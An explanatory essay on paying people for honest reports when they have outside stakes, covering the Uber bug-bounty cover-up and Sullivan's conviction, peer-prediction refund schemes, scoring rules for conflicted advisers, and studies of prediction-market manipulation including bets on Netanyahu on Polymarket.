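In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, the crime of knowingly concealing someone else's felony. Neither offence depends on the rules of a bug bounty. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. He warned that in a similar case tomorrow, even a defendant with "the character of Pope Francis" would go to prison. Sidley's *Uber Data Breach Results in Corporate Cooperation and Executive Conviction* reports that Sullivan appears to be the first corporate executive prosecuted for his response to a security incident that criminals caused.

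The FTC withdrew its acceptance of an earlier settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with additional reporting duties. In 2018 Uber also agreed to pay $148 million to the fifty states and the District of Columbia for the breach and for reporting it late.

Even that sum might not deter every company. If managers expect a cover-up to fail one time in ten, its expected cost is $14.8 million, so a company that thought honest disclosure would cost $20 million would still save money by staying silent. Criminal liability changes this calculation because it falls on the person who makes the decision, and the company cannot take on a prison sentence for its security officer.

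On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement had given the hackers permission retroactively, so there was no felony for him to conceal. His lawyer told the judges that nobody had ever been prosecuted after a bug bounty agreement, Courthouse News reported, and Judge McKeown called the argument "troubling". The court upheld both convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. It held that access to a computer is authorised or unauthorised at the moment it happens, and that a later nondisclosure agreement could not make the hackers' conduct lawful.

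McKeown pointed out that a power to change permission afterwards would also threaten honest researchers. A company could invite someone to test its systems, dislike the report and withdraw permission retroactively, making the lawful testing a crime. Extortionists could also steal data and demand that the company rewrite its bounty terms to excuse them. The opinion did not decide whether a bounty programme can give researchers permission in advance. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows that the court declined to hear Sullivan's case.

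### Limiting the company's discretion

There is little evidence on how often companies and researchers disagree. Paganini reports that Apple has paid $35 million to 800 researchers since 2020, and ForkLog puts Google's payments for 2025 at about $17 million, but these totals include only accepted reports. Counting rejections would not measure disagreement either, because many reports are mistaken or repeat earlier ones. Independent experts could produce a useful figure by reviewing a random sample of rejected reports and judging how many deserved payment. This sample would still miss cases like Uber's, in which the company accepted the report and misdescribed it.

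Researchers can cite a company's published payment scale when they think it has paid them too little, but the scale binds the company only loosely if the company keeps the right to depart from it. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, provides a calculator for estimating rewards in its *Bug Bounty Program* but states that the estimates can change and don't guarantee a specific amount. Some flexibility is reasonable because the same kind of flaw can be harmless in one product and disastrous in another.

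Apple has gone further with Target Flags, which let researchers show objectively how much an attack can achieve. For some of its top categories, the flags help determine which award a report qualifies for. This resembles Knuteson's version with a test agreed in advance. An Apple engineer still has to confirm the report, but it is harder to call an attack trivial when the researcher has captured the flag for a serious one. Researchers also don't have to wait for Apple to fix the flaw before it processes their award. A flag does not show whether someone has already used the flaw against customers, which is what a company worried about disclosure duties would most want to hide.

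A researcher who thinks a company has cheated her can ask the platform that hosts the programme to mediate. But the companies are the platform's paying customers, so a mediator who often sides with researchers may lose the platform business. Mediators also hear only about disputes, and in the Uber case neither side had any reason to complain.

Another approach is for a third party to pay the researcher. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative buys flaws in other firms' products and reports them to those firms. The affected company does not pay for the report, so it cannot save money by rejecting it. But the Initiative prices each flaw individually and publishes no fixed list, so the researcher depends on its judgement instead of the company's. The affected company still decides what to tell its customers.

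A disclosure deadline limits how long a company can keep quiet about a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team of salaried researchers, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Bounty hunters are in a weaker position because publishing can lose them their reward. Under Apple's guidelines, anyone who publicly discloses a flaw before a fix is available is no longer eligible for payment. The threat of publication is therefore a better check on wrongful rejection than on delay. A researcher whose report Apple rejects has little left to lose by publishing, but one whose report is accepted could lose the whole award by publishing before the fix, even if Apple takes a year to release it.

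Deadlines work only if researchers can speak without fear of prosecution. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the programme's rules. Without one, a company could answer a complaint about an unpaid bounty by threatening to report the researcher for hacking. However, the promise binds only the company. Uber agreed not to seek criminal remedies against the hackers if they kept their promises, but federal prosecutors charged them anyway, and both pleaded guilty in 2019.

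The protection also needs a limit. InformationWeek's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Trial of Uber's Former Chief Security Officer* describes how an argument over whether a flaw is real can escalate. The researcher exploits the flaw to prove it exists, then keeps personal data until the company pays. The company then has a breach to report, even if both sides agree to call it something else.

Uber could have limited the damage by requiring someone outside the security team to approve any payment above the cap and any report involving customers' data. The reviewer would have to sign personally, because Sullivan told colleagues that he had informed the general counsel when he had not. A reviewer employed by the company might still put its interests first. An outside reviewer with a duty to tell the regulator would be harder to influence, but companies might then settle more awkward cases privately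 instead of through their bounty programmes.

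## Customers and advisers with a stake in the decision

Some companies promise customers a refund if a service falls below an agreed standard. Customers already know how well the service worked, so asking them is cheaper than paying an outside firm to measure it. But if their answers determine the size of their refunds, even satisfied customers have a reason to complain. A company can't check such a complaint the way it can test a software flaw that a researcher reports, because nobody can go back and measure how quickly a page loaded on one customer's screen.

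Peer prediction pays people for reports that nobody can check, based on how well those reports match other people's. The scheme that paid Alice for her opinion of Bob the plumber is an example. It works because her own experience changes what she expects other customers to report. She puts the chance that another customer was satisfied at 87 percent if Bob does a good job for her, and at 39 percent if he does a bad one. A payment for matching a positive report is therefore worth more than twice as much to her after a good job as after a bad one.

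### The margin as a constraint

Jurca and Faltings require honesty to beat lying by at least the margin for truth-telling, which they call Λ. Let G be the payment for a positive report that matches another positive one, and B the payment for a negative report that matches another negative one. With Alice's beliefs, the requirement becomes two inequalities:

0.87 × G − 0.13 × B ≥ Λ (after a good job)

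0.61 × B − 0.39 × G ≥ Λ (after a bad job)

The left side of each line is her expected earnings from an honest report minus those from a false one. The cheapest payments that satisfy both lines are G = 1.54Λ and B = 2.62Λ.

Comparing each report with three others instead of one makes the same margin cheaper. The cheapest scheme then pays only when all four customers agree, because Alice's experience changes her estimate of unanimous agreement more than her estimate of any other result. The customers could still agree to call every job bad and collect the full payment. To prevent this, Jurca and Faltings pay a report mainly when exactly two of the other three agree with it. A customer who knows that everyone else will say "bad" then does slightly better by saying "good". They prove that this protection needs at least four customers.

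The table applies their formulas to the plumber example and shows the average payment for one honest report.

| Margin for truth-telling | One comparison report | Three comparison reports | Three, with protection against a shared lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.41 | $1.15 | $1.82 |
| $10 | $14.06 | $11.54 | $18.22 |
| $50 | $70.31 | $57.68 | $91.09 |

The protection in the last column covers only lies in which every customer follows the same plan. It also fails if customers tell each other what they will report. Once Alice knows what the other three will report, she knows what each possible report will earn her, and those amounts are the same whether Bob did a good job or a bad one. No payment scheme can then make her strictly prefer the truth in both cases.

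### When every complaint adds to the refund

A fixed margin can offset a fixed tip from Bob. A refund is more complicated because its size depends on what everybody reports. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) studies a web service that pays every customer a refund of R multiplied by the share of customers who complain. If R is $100 and 10 of 40 customers complain, all 40 get $25. Each extra complaint adds $2.50 to everyone's refund, including the complainer's, so without further payments every customer complains and gets $100.

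To counter this, the company adds a side payment. It chooses another customer at random, and if the two reports match, it pays

α × (1/share − 1),

where "share" is the fraction of reports on similar services that gave the same answer. If the reports differ, the customer loses α. Matching on a rare answer earns more than matching on a common one, because people who give the common answer would often match by luck.

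Suppose the customers share Alice's beliefs, so that three-quarters of honest reports are good, and α is $4. Two matching good reports earn $1.33 each, and two matching bad ones earn $12 each. A customer who had good service expects to gain $0.64 from an honest report and to lose $1.92 from a false complaint. Lying therefore costs her $2.56 in side payments but adds only $2.50 to her refund, so she expects to be six cents better off if she reports honestly.

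Goel and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium whenever

α > R/(n × δ),

where n is the number of customers and δ measures how strongly one customer's good experience predicts another's. In this example δ is 0.64, and α has to exceed $3.91. With more customers, each complaint moves the refund less, so α can be smaller. The side payments to all the customers together come to about $75 however many customers there are. The refunds they save grow with the number of customers. With 40, honest reporting costs the company about $1,075, compared with $4,000 if everyone complains.

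Everyone complaining is also an equilibrium, though, and customers prefer it. If they all report "bad", the side payments are zero and each customer collects the full $100, compared with about $27 under honest reporting. No scheme can make honesty more attractive than that unless the company pays out more than the full refund.

Goel and colleagues therefore rely on a few customers who tell the truth regardless of the money. The company does not need to know who they are. If most customers complain automatically, good reports become rare, so a match between two of them pays a lot. If 10 percent of customers are honest, α has to rise from $3.91 to about $14.50. A truthful good report then has a 9 percent chance of earning about $179 and otherwise loses $14.50. On average this is better than complaining falsely, but a customer who dislikes gambling might still prefer to lie because it is safer.

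They tested the savings on measurements that 339 trusted users had made of 5,825 web services. With about 40 users per service, the company saved nearly as much as it would have if everyone had been honest without being paid. However, the trusted users had no refund to gain, and the simulation assigned their strategies. The simulation tests how much the scheme costs if people respond as the theory predicts, but it doesn't test whether they would.

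The proof also depends on each complaint having a small effect. If the company pays the full $100 only when at least 30 percent of customers complain, one report can decide the whole refund. A customer who sees a 10 percent chance of casting the deciding complaint expects to gain $10 by lying, four times as much as before. Goel and colleagues say that such thresholds lead to different results. A person with ten accounts is also harder to deter, because each false complaint raises all ten of her refunds and her own reports may be used to check one another.

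### An adviser who shades a forecast

Forecasts are easier to pay for than reviews because the buyer can eventually check them against what happened. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) divides payment schemes by whether the truth becomes public. If it does, the buyer can score a report against it with a proper scoring rule, and an adviser with no outside stake does best by being honest, whatever others report. If it doesn't, the buyer has to compare reports with each other, and honesty is best only when the others are honest too.

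The quadratic rule is a common proper scoring rule. The city pays an adviser b dollars minus b times the square of her error. If she reports a 30 percent chance of a storm, her error is 0.7 if the storm comes and 0.3 if it does not. For an adviser who believes the probability is q and reports r, the expected payment is

b − b × q(1 − q) − b × (r − q)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is smallest when r equals q. Now suppose she also gains c × r from outside, because the city spends more when she reports a higher risk. She chooses r to maximise

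c × r − b × (r − q)².

The derivative is c − 2b(r − q). Setting it to zero gives r = q + c/(2b), so she exaggerates by c/(2b). With b = $100 and c = $20, she exaggerates by 10 percentage points. If she believes the risk is 30 percent, she reports 40 percent, which lowers her expected score by $1 and gains her $2 in outside money.

Each percentage point of exaggeration earns her 20 cents. The first point costs her one cent, the second three cents and the tenth 19 cents. The eleventh would cost 21 cents, so she stops at ten. Raising b tenfold, to $1,000, reduces the exaggeration to one point, and raising it tenfold again reduces it to a tenth of a point, but no finite b eliminates it.

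A lump sum for one particular lie is easier to outbid. If a developer offers an adviser $5 to report 50 percent when she believes 30 percent, the lie costs her $4 at b = $100, so she takes the money. At b = $150 it costs her $6, and she refuses. Raising b works here only because her belief is far from the report the developer wants. Even at b = $150, an adviser who believes 49 percent would lose less than two cents by reporting 50.

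Decisions with a sharp threshold are therefore especially vulnerable to advisers' outside stakes. Wüthrich and colleagues consider decisions that jump at a threshold probability, such as a city's decision to build a barrier only if the risk reaches 50 percent. They prove that for some beliefs the decision will be wrong by at least a sixteenth of the jump, however large the budget and however small the advisers' stakes.

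### Compensating a known stake

A decision maker who knows exactly what an adviser stands to gain can cancel the gain. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain, but he gets a kickback if she picks the hall. If the kickback is $50, she can pay him $50 whenever she picks the park. He then gets the same $50 from either choice, and adding an ordinary scoring rule makes honesty his best option.

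For the adviser who gains $20 per unit of reported probability, the city would deduct $20 × r from her pay. If it knew her stake only to within $5, the deduction would leave her a stake of at most $5 per unit, and with b = $100 she would distort her report by at most 0.025. Boutilier proves more general limits on how far an expert will misreport and how much worse the decision can get. He also shows that strong incentives near the points where the decision changes can provide much of this protection.

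The mayor's solution is awkward because she matches a kickback with public money. An expert who expects compensation for a conflict of interest also has a reason to exaggerate it, and he may refuse the job if the compensation is a deduction.

### Twenty advisers and a flood barrier

Wüthrich and colleagues assume that the city does not know its advisers' stakes. In their example it plans to spend $30 million on flood barriers, plus $1 million for each percentage point in the advisers' average forecast. Spending therefore ranges from $30 million to $130 million. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that for some beliefs the distortion under any payment scheme is at least

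(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n).

Here γ is the advisers' combined gain from each extra dollar of spending, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is how much spending rises as the average forecast goes from zero to one, and n is the number of advisers. The slope ℓ is squared because when the city's spending responds more to forecasts, advisers gain more from a lie and each lie harms the city more.

The adaptive-payment mechanism rewards accuracy most where changes in the report most affect the decision. If only a tenth of the range of reports affects spending, the reward for accuracy is 5.5 times as strong there, and half as strong elsewhere, as under a rule that spreads the same budget evenly. In the flood example, spending responds equally across the whole range, so the mechanism becomes an ordinary quadratic rule plus a fixed fee.

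Suppose the city has 20 advisers and a budget of $5 million. An adviser who reports 90 percent gets $124,600 if a severe flood comes within five years and $49,600 if it does not, so b, as defined above, is about $41,667. If each adviser gains a twentieth of a cent for every dollar the city spends, raising a report from zero to one is worth $2,500 to her. By the formula c/(2b), she exaggerates her report by 0.03. If all 20 advisers exaggerate by this much, the city spends $3 million too much. If half of them instead own property that the barriers would devalue by as much as the others gain, the errors cancel.

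Wüthrich and colleagues prove an upper bound of $6 million on the distortion in this case. They also prove that even the best possible scheme leaves a distortion of at least about $15,000. Both bounds depend on stakes, budget and slope in the same way, but they differ by a factor of about 400. A better scheme might therefore avoid most of the $3 million.

Recruiting more advisers helps less than the formula first suggests. With 100 advisers and the same combined stake, the overspending falls to $600,000. But if every newcomer has as large a stake as each of the original 20, it stays at $3 million, because each adviser has less influence but also a smaller reward for accuracy. A larger panel helps the city if the new members have no stake or if their interests conflict.

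### Why a briber can be priced out

A construction company is easier to deter than an adviser with her own stake, because the bribe in the model is a share of everything the city spends, including the $30 million it would have spent anyway.

Suppose the company earns 5 percent of the city's spending and promises the 20 advisers a combined 1 percent of it. They exaggerate as before, and spending rises by $3 million, which is worth $150,000 to the company. If the city would have spent $80 million with honest advice, the bribe is 1 percent of $83 million, or $830,000. Even at the $30 million minimum, the company would pay $330,000. A smaller offer also loses money, because it reduces the extra spending along with the bribe.

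A larger budget makes advisers respond less to any given bribe, and past a certain point no bribe is worth offering. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that a budget of $100 million would be enough with one adviser, $5 million with 20, and $1 million with 100. A $100 million budget is far too large for a project of this size. But when 100 advisers share $1 million, one whose report is 20 points off loses only about $67 on average.

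The result also requires the city to spend something even if every adviser puts the risk at zero. Otherwise the company could promise a share of the spending and pay almost entirely for spending that the lie caused, because the city would spend close to nothing without the lie.

A company could avoid the $30 million minimum by promising the advisers 1 percent of spending above $30 million. They would have the same reason to exaggerate, but if honest spending were $35 million, the company would pay only $80,000 for its $150,000 gain. If the company could see individual reports, it could instead pay advisers directly for raising them. Raising a report by three points costs each adviser only $37.50 in expected score, so $750 would cover the losses of all 20. The theorem applies to neither contract, because it assumes that the bribe is a share of the whole decision. Keeping individual reports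 secret would make the second contract harder to enforce, but the company could enforce the first using only the city's published accounts.

### Outcomes, collusion and earlier work

The scoring rule needs an outcome that everyone can observe and that the advisers cannot influence. A storm qualifies, although the advisers may wait up to five years to be paid. The model also assumes that the advisers act independently. If they agreed to share their gains, they could coordinate their exaggeration, because each adviser's report also raises the value of the others' stakes. In the example with 20 equal stakes, an adviser who cared about the group's combined gain would act as if her own stake were 20 times as large. She would exaggerate by 60 points instead of 3, or by less if that would take her report above 100 percent.

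Where no outcome ever becomes public, the city would have to use peer prediction instead. Wüthrich and colleagues write that they know of no peer-prediction model that handles outside incentives, but they overlook Goel and colleagues, who treat exactly this problem for refunds. The claim by Wüthrich and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the margin in Jurca and Faltings, a paper cited in the same paragraph. The margin is a simpler tool, since the designer has to guess the size of the outside gain, but its stated purpose is to offset such gains.

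They also believe theirs is the first paper on information elicitation to formalise advisers with a stake in the decision, but Boutilier did so in 2011, and they do not cite him. Boutilier starts from what the decision maker knows about an expert's stake. Their work goes further by working out what a limited budget can achieve without that knowledge, and by adding a briber who chooses the stake.

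### Lending in Uganda and grants in India

Wüthrich and colleagues also tried their adaptive-payment mechanism in a simulation of small loans. The simulation used 340 reports from an earlier study with Makerere University, in which they asked people in four Ugandan villages how likely their neighbours were to repay a loan. They lent about $80 to each of 79 farmers, and 85 percent repaid in full. The earlier study did not use the mechanism itself.

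The simulated lender earns 20 percent on a loan if the borrower repays it and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. If it lends the full amount to everyone, it makes 2 cents per dollar. It can instead ask a panel of recommenders about each borrower and lend more to those with better reports, but a friend of the borrower may offer bribes worth up to 10 percent of the loan. The lender always makes at least a small loan, which meets the requirement for a minimum decision and lets it observe whether the borrower repays.

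| Recommenders per borrower | Best profit, as a share of the maximum loan |
|---|---|
| None (lend to everyone) | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.86% |
| 500 | 3.75% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% |

With a lending rule that responds less to the reports, even ten recommenders can beat lending to everyone. But the large gains require panels larger than any village could supply. In the Ugandan data, each borrower had about four reports. By the theorem's formula, the most profitable rule with 500 recommenders needs a budget of about 75 cents for an $80 loan, so each person would earn a fraction of a cent. With ten recommenders, the same rule would need $37.50, far more than the lender could expect to earn in interest.

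In the simulation, Wüthrich and colleagues also set the budget high enough for the theorem to apply and then treat every report as honest. They give each recommender an independent estimate that is right on average. A lender would most want to test these assumptions. Real neighbours hear the same rumours, so the five-hundredth opinion may add no information to the first ten.

*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) reports a field experiment in India that shows how people behave when a friend's money depends on their answers. The researchers asked owners of very small businesses to rank their peers by who would make the best use of extra capital. The study covered 1,345 entrepreneurs, according to a summary by Duarte for the Harvard Kennedy School. The researchers gave $100 grants to a randomly chosen third of them, so they could compare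 the rankings with what the money achieved.

The neighbours were good at identifying which businesses would earn the most from additional capital. The average business earned 9.4 percent a month on it, while those that the community ranked in the top third earned an estimated 24 to 30 percent. But the researchers had told half of the respondents that their rankings would influence who got a grant, and these people favoured friends and family, according to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*.

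Two simple measures reduced the favouritism, according to a blog post on *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*. People gave their rankings in front of others, and they received small payments for rankings that matched the community's consensus. The payments are a simple form of peer prediction. They can help even when a friend's grant is much larger than the payment, because a respondent values a friend's $100 less than her own, and one ranking among several only slightly changes the friend's chances. Reporting in public adds a deterrent that none of the formulas include, since a neighbour who hears a false ranking can object on the spot. Public reporting would work less well where the whole group wants the same false answer, as customers do when every complaint raises everyone's refund.

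## Traders who profit from a misleading market price

A prediction market is open to anyone willing to bet, unlike a panel of advisers chosen and paid by a city. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 64 cents serves as a forecast that the event has a 64 percent chance of happening. People who think the price is wrong can make money by correcting it. But people who want others to act on a wrong price can create one by trading, without interfering with how the bets are settled.

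### What a trader earns for moving the price

The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule, in which traders take turns under a single proper scoring rule. Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one. After the event, the sponsor pays her the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the forecast from p to r receives

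b × ln(r/p) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

A negative amount is a loss, and b sets the size of the stakes. For example, a market on whether flu will be widespread this winter might have b at $100 and a price of 50 percent. A trader who believes the chance is 64 percent and moves the price to match wins $24.69 if flu is widespread and loses $32.85 if it is not. By her own estimate, she gains $3.97 on average, which is more than she would expect from moving the price anywhere else. If she moved it to 80 percent instead, she would expect to lose $2.91.

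The next trader earns money only for moving the price from 64 percent to wherever he leaves it. So the sponsor pays for the total movement, not for each trader's opinion. If the market starts at 50 percent, the sponsor can lose at most $69.31, however many people trade.

*Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) gives the hypothetical example of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention running such a market to decide how many flu vaccines to buy. A vaccine company would sell more if the final price were high. If the company trades last, believes the chance is 64 percent, and gains $1 in sales for each percentage point in the final price, it does best by setting the price at 80. Compared with a price of 64, this reduces its expected trading profit by $6.88 but increases its sales by $16.

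### Paying for another trader's trust

A company that trades first has to persuade whoever trades next. In Chen and colleagues' model, the company moves the price once, and then a second trader, here a doctor, moves it once. Each has a private reading of flu activity, either high or low. The doctor has no outside stake and knows exactly what the company stands to gain.

In one of their examples, the company believes the chance of widespread flu is 64 percent after a high reading and 54 percent after a low one. If the doctor also knew the company's reading, his own forecast would be ten points higher after a high reading than after a low one. A company with a low reading would therefore gain $10 in sales by passing it off as high. The table shows how much expected trading profit the company gives up by setting prices other than the one that matches its belief.

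| Price the company sets | Cost after a high reading | Cost after a low reading |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | $2.05 | $0 |
| 64% | $0 | $2.10 |
| 74.7% | $2.80 | $10 |
| 82.7% | $10 | $22 |

If the doctor took a price of 64 percent as proof of a high reading, a company with a low reading would pay $2.10 to set that price and earn $10, so plain honesty is not an equilibrium. At 74.7 percent, the lie costs as much as it earns. A company with a high reading can set that price for $2.80, and the doctor can infer from the price that the reading is high. A company with a low reading sets 54 percent. The doctor then combines both readings in the final price, so no information is lost.

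The outside stake costs the honest company $2.80, which the doctor earns as extra profit by correcting the overshoot. Anyone who reads the price between the two trades sees 74.7 percent when the company's information supports only 64. Chen and colleagues compare the overshoot to Spence's account of education, in which able workers take a costly degree because less able workers would find it too expensive to do the same.

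They prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists exactly when a company with a high reading would be willing to push the price at least as far as a company with a low one. This condition always holds if the two readings are independent, meaning that knowing one does not help predict the other.

It can fail when the readings are related. In a second example, flu is certain if both readings are high, but the readings nearly always disagree. With the example's free parameter set at 1 percent, a company with a low reading is 98 percent sure that the doctor has a high one. If it could convince the doctor that its own reading is high, the final price would probably jump from 2 percent to 100, so the deception is worth about $96. A company with a high reading expects the doctor's to be low, so being believed is worth only $4 to it. The liar would push the price as far as 66 percent and the honest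 company no further than 12, so the liar would be willing to copy any price the honest company would accept.

Even in the first example, the traders may settle on an equilibrium that reveals nothing, in which the company sets the price at 64 percent whatever its reading. The doctor would then rely on the initial odds, which make a high reading 90 percent likely, and the final price would be nine points too high whenever the reading was low. Chen and colleagues argue that the revealing equilibrium is more natural, but the uninformative one still passes their test for reasonable beliefs. A company with a high reading would have to pay $2.80 to remove the doctor's remaining doubt and would gain only $1 in sales.

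A sponsor can make honesty more profitable than pretending by raising b. After a low reading, the company makes $2.10 more by telling the truth, as the table shows, before counting the $10 that pretending earns. This difference grows in proportion to b, so once b exceeds about $476, pretending costs the company more than it earns. Raising b that far also increases the sponsor's largest possible loss from $69 to about $330.

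### When nobody knows who has a stake

The costly move works because the doctor knows the company has a stake. Suppose he knows only that it might have one. A company without a stake has no reason to spend money to earn his trust, so after a high reading it sets the price at 64 percent. A company with a stake and a low reading can copy that price for $2.10.

Chen and colleagues prove that if a successful deception is worth more than the cost of copying, no equilibrium lets the doctor tell these two companies apart, however small the chance of a stake. In the example, a stake of 21 cents per percentage point is enough. If there is an even chance of a $1 stake, and every company that has one sets the price to 64 percent, a doctor who sees that price should be 95 percent confident that the reading is high. The final price is then about half a point too low after an honest trade and 9.5 points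 too high after a lie.

### A trader who does not mind losing

Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a trader who ignores her losses. Their example is an assistant professor awaiting a tenure decision while a market forecasts how often other researchers will cite her paper. A costly trade is not evidence of what she knows, because she would make it whatever she knew.

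If the next trader knows who the manipulator is, he ignores her trade and sets the price by his own information. If he suspects nothing, she trades as if she had the best possible news, and he believes her. If he thinks a manipulator may be present, she varies her claims among several of the most favourable signals, because the best possible news may be so rare that always claiming it would give her away. If she trades last, she can set the price wherever she likes.

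For markets where nobody suspects the manipulator, Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far one trade can move the price. Suppose the limit is five points and the price is 50. An honest trader who thinks the price should be 53 will move it only three points, and the others can work out what he knows. A manipulator who pretends to think it should be 95 will move it the full five points turn after turn. She will therefore probably be the last to stop short of the limit, and the sponsor can close the market once everyone else has stopped short of it.

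The simulations covered markets with two to four traders and limits from one point to 50. In the best cases, closing early cut the error to a tenth of what it would have been with continued trading. With small enough limits, the manipulator finished last more than 80 percent of the time in most settings. In a two-trader market without limits, she would finish last half the time. The method worked worst when honest traders also tended to have very favourable news, because their trades then looked like the manipulator's.

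The limits have drawbacks. The number of rounds rises exponentially as the limit shrinks, although the most accurate limits often required fewer than ten. A limit can also be so tight that every honest trader would trade up to it whatever he knew. His trade then reveals nothing, and the manipulator gets more turns before the others finish. Closing the market early also discards information when the last trader is honest. In simulations without a manipulator, the average loss of accuracy was negligible, but Huang and Shoham attribute this mostly to their choice of bell-shaped distributions, in which extreme signals are rare. The loss could be much larger in a market where one honest trader occasionally has decisive news.

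The simulated manipulator also does not adapt to the early closing. A real manipulator who knew the rule could claim moderately good news and finish sooner, or open several accounts and use the limit in each.

### Whether prices recover

Economists have tested manipulation by placing bets and watching how other people respond. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, bet $500 or $1,000 on horses at racetracks and then cancelled the bets. He compared each horse with another that had similar starting odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew a little extra money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero. His results suggest that some bettors read information into the large bets and others did not.

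Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied election betting in the early twentieth century, when party operatives openly backed their own candidates. They also placed 15 bets on two linked contracts for the 2000 presidential election on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. Chen and colleagues report that during the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members urging them to buy its shares, which affected the price temporarily. In historical cases like these, nobody knows where the price would have gone without the manipulation.

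Chen and colleagues describe a 2006 laboratory experiment in which Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave people different information about the value of an asset and let them trade it. In some sessions, half the traders received a bonus that rose with the median price. Everyone knew that such traders were present but not who they were. The traders with the bonus tried to push prices up, but the others responded by accepting trades only at lower prices, and prices were no less accurate than in sessions without the bonus. This is a better result than the theory of uncertain stakes would suggest. Chen and colleagues point out that the bonus depended on prices throughout the session, while their company cares only about the final price.

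A 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had not had "much of a discernible effect on prices, except during a short transition phase". Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, challenge this conclusion with a much larger field experiment. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users create their own questions and could at the time convert their winnings into donations to charity. They randomly assigned each market to have its price pushed up by five percentage points, pushed down by five, or left alone, and used a single bet for each push. They then recorded the prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60.

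The bets opened a ten-point gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Rhode and Strumpf made only 15 bets on two contracts, probably too few to detect an effect that lasted so long. Camerer had cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, and racegoers may also agree more closely on what the odds should be.

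Markets with more traders recovered faster. In a week, the gap closed by 33 percent in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17 percent in the rest. It closed by 47 percent in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, and by 23 percent in the others. Most of these differences are statistically weak, but they fit Rasooly and Rozzi's proposed explanation that traders who treat the price as evidence partly believe a false one, and do so less when they have another forecast to consult.

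The low stakes on Manifold might explain why nobody corrected the prices. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore ran a second experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They spent an average of $15.72 per market to move each price by four points. Six days later, prices were still higher on average in the markets they had pushed up. The gap seemed to close faster than in the first experiment, though the sample was too small to be sure. They had planned to record only a week of prices, because there were too few markets to learn much about longer periods. The experiment does not show whether the effect would have lasted for months.

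### Losses as a subsidy

Some economists think manipulators can make prices more accurate. If a manipulator pays 60 cents for a share worth 40, the seller expects to gain 20 cents. The manipulator's losses raise the reward for knowing the truth, so more people find it worthwhile to study the question and bet against her.

Hanson and Oprea developed this argument in 2009. In their model, as Huang and Shoham summarise it, manipulators' average target price has no effect on the market price, and greater uncertainty about the target makes prices more accurate on average. But the model assumes that the other traders know the average target and how widely it varies. Huang and Shoham find it unsurprising that traders who know the usual direction of manipulation can cancel it out. They add that the result concerns average accuracy and does not apply to market scoring rules.

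The argument also depends on how much money a manipulator leaves for others to win. In their main experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market in which a five-point push would have cost more than $2. Under the standard version of Manifold's pricing formula, someone who spends $2 to move a price from 50 to 55 percent, when 50 percent is correct, loses about 10 cents on average. A trader who pushes the price back can expect to win only those 10 cents, so few people will research the question. If the loss stayed in proportion, a $20,000 push would offer other traders almost $1,000.

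Traders earn especially little by correcting small pushes. In the flu market with b at $100, moving the price from 50 to 55 percent leaves 50 cents of expected profit for whoever corrects it, while moving it to 70 percent leaves $8.72. A push four times as large thus makes the reward about 17 times as large. The subsidy therefore protects better against a wild price than against a plausible one.

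The effect of manipulation in very large markets is less clear. Pushing the price far from its true value gives other traders a large reward for correcting it, but Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effect might last longer there. Cautious traders might be unwilling to bet enough to reverse it, those with little capital might be unable to, and others might take an expensive bet as a sign of knowledge. Nobody has tested this, because the bets would cost too much and there are few such markets.

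### Bets on Netanyahu

A dispute over Israel's 2026 election shows how hard it is to recognise a manipulator from trades alone. On 30 July the newspaper Haaretz published an investigation of bets on whether Benjamin Netanyahu would remain prime minister. The bets were placed on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency prediction market whose traders use nicknames. According to IsraelInfo's Russian-language summary, *«Гаарец»: кто накачивает ставки на победу Нетаньяху на Polymarket*, one anonymous account, 25xp, held about a quarter of the bets on Netanyahu.

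The account had put about $40,000 into Netanyahu shares, nearly always after bad polls had pushed the price down. On 26 June a trader called turo, who had bet $83,000 against Netanyahu, lowered the price by eight points. A few hours later 25xp spent $20,500 and returned it to its earlier level. Another account, OnlyBibi2026, bet only on Netanyahu and held shares worth about $13,000.

These sums mattered because the market was thin. It held only about $760,000 at the time. The turnover of almost $30 million that Polymarket advertised counted every trade since the market opened. Four-fifths of the people who had bet on Netanyahu had risked less than $10, while three accounts held almost a third of the bets on him.

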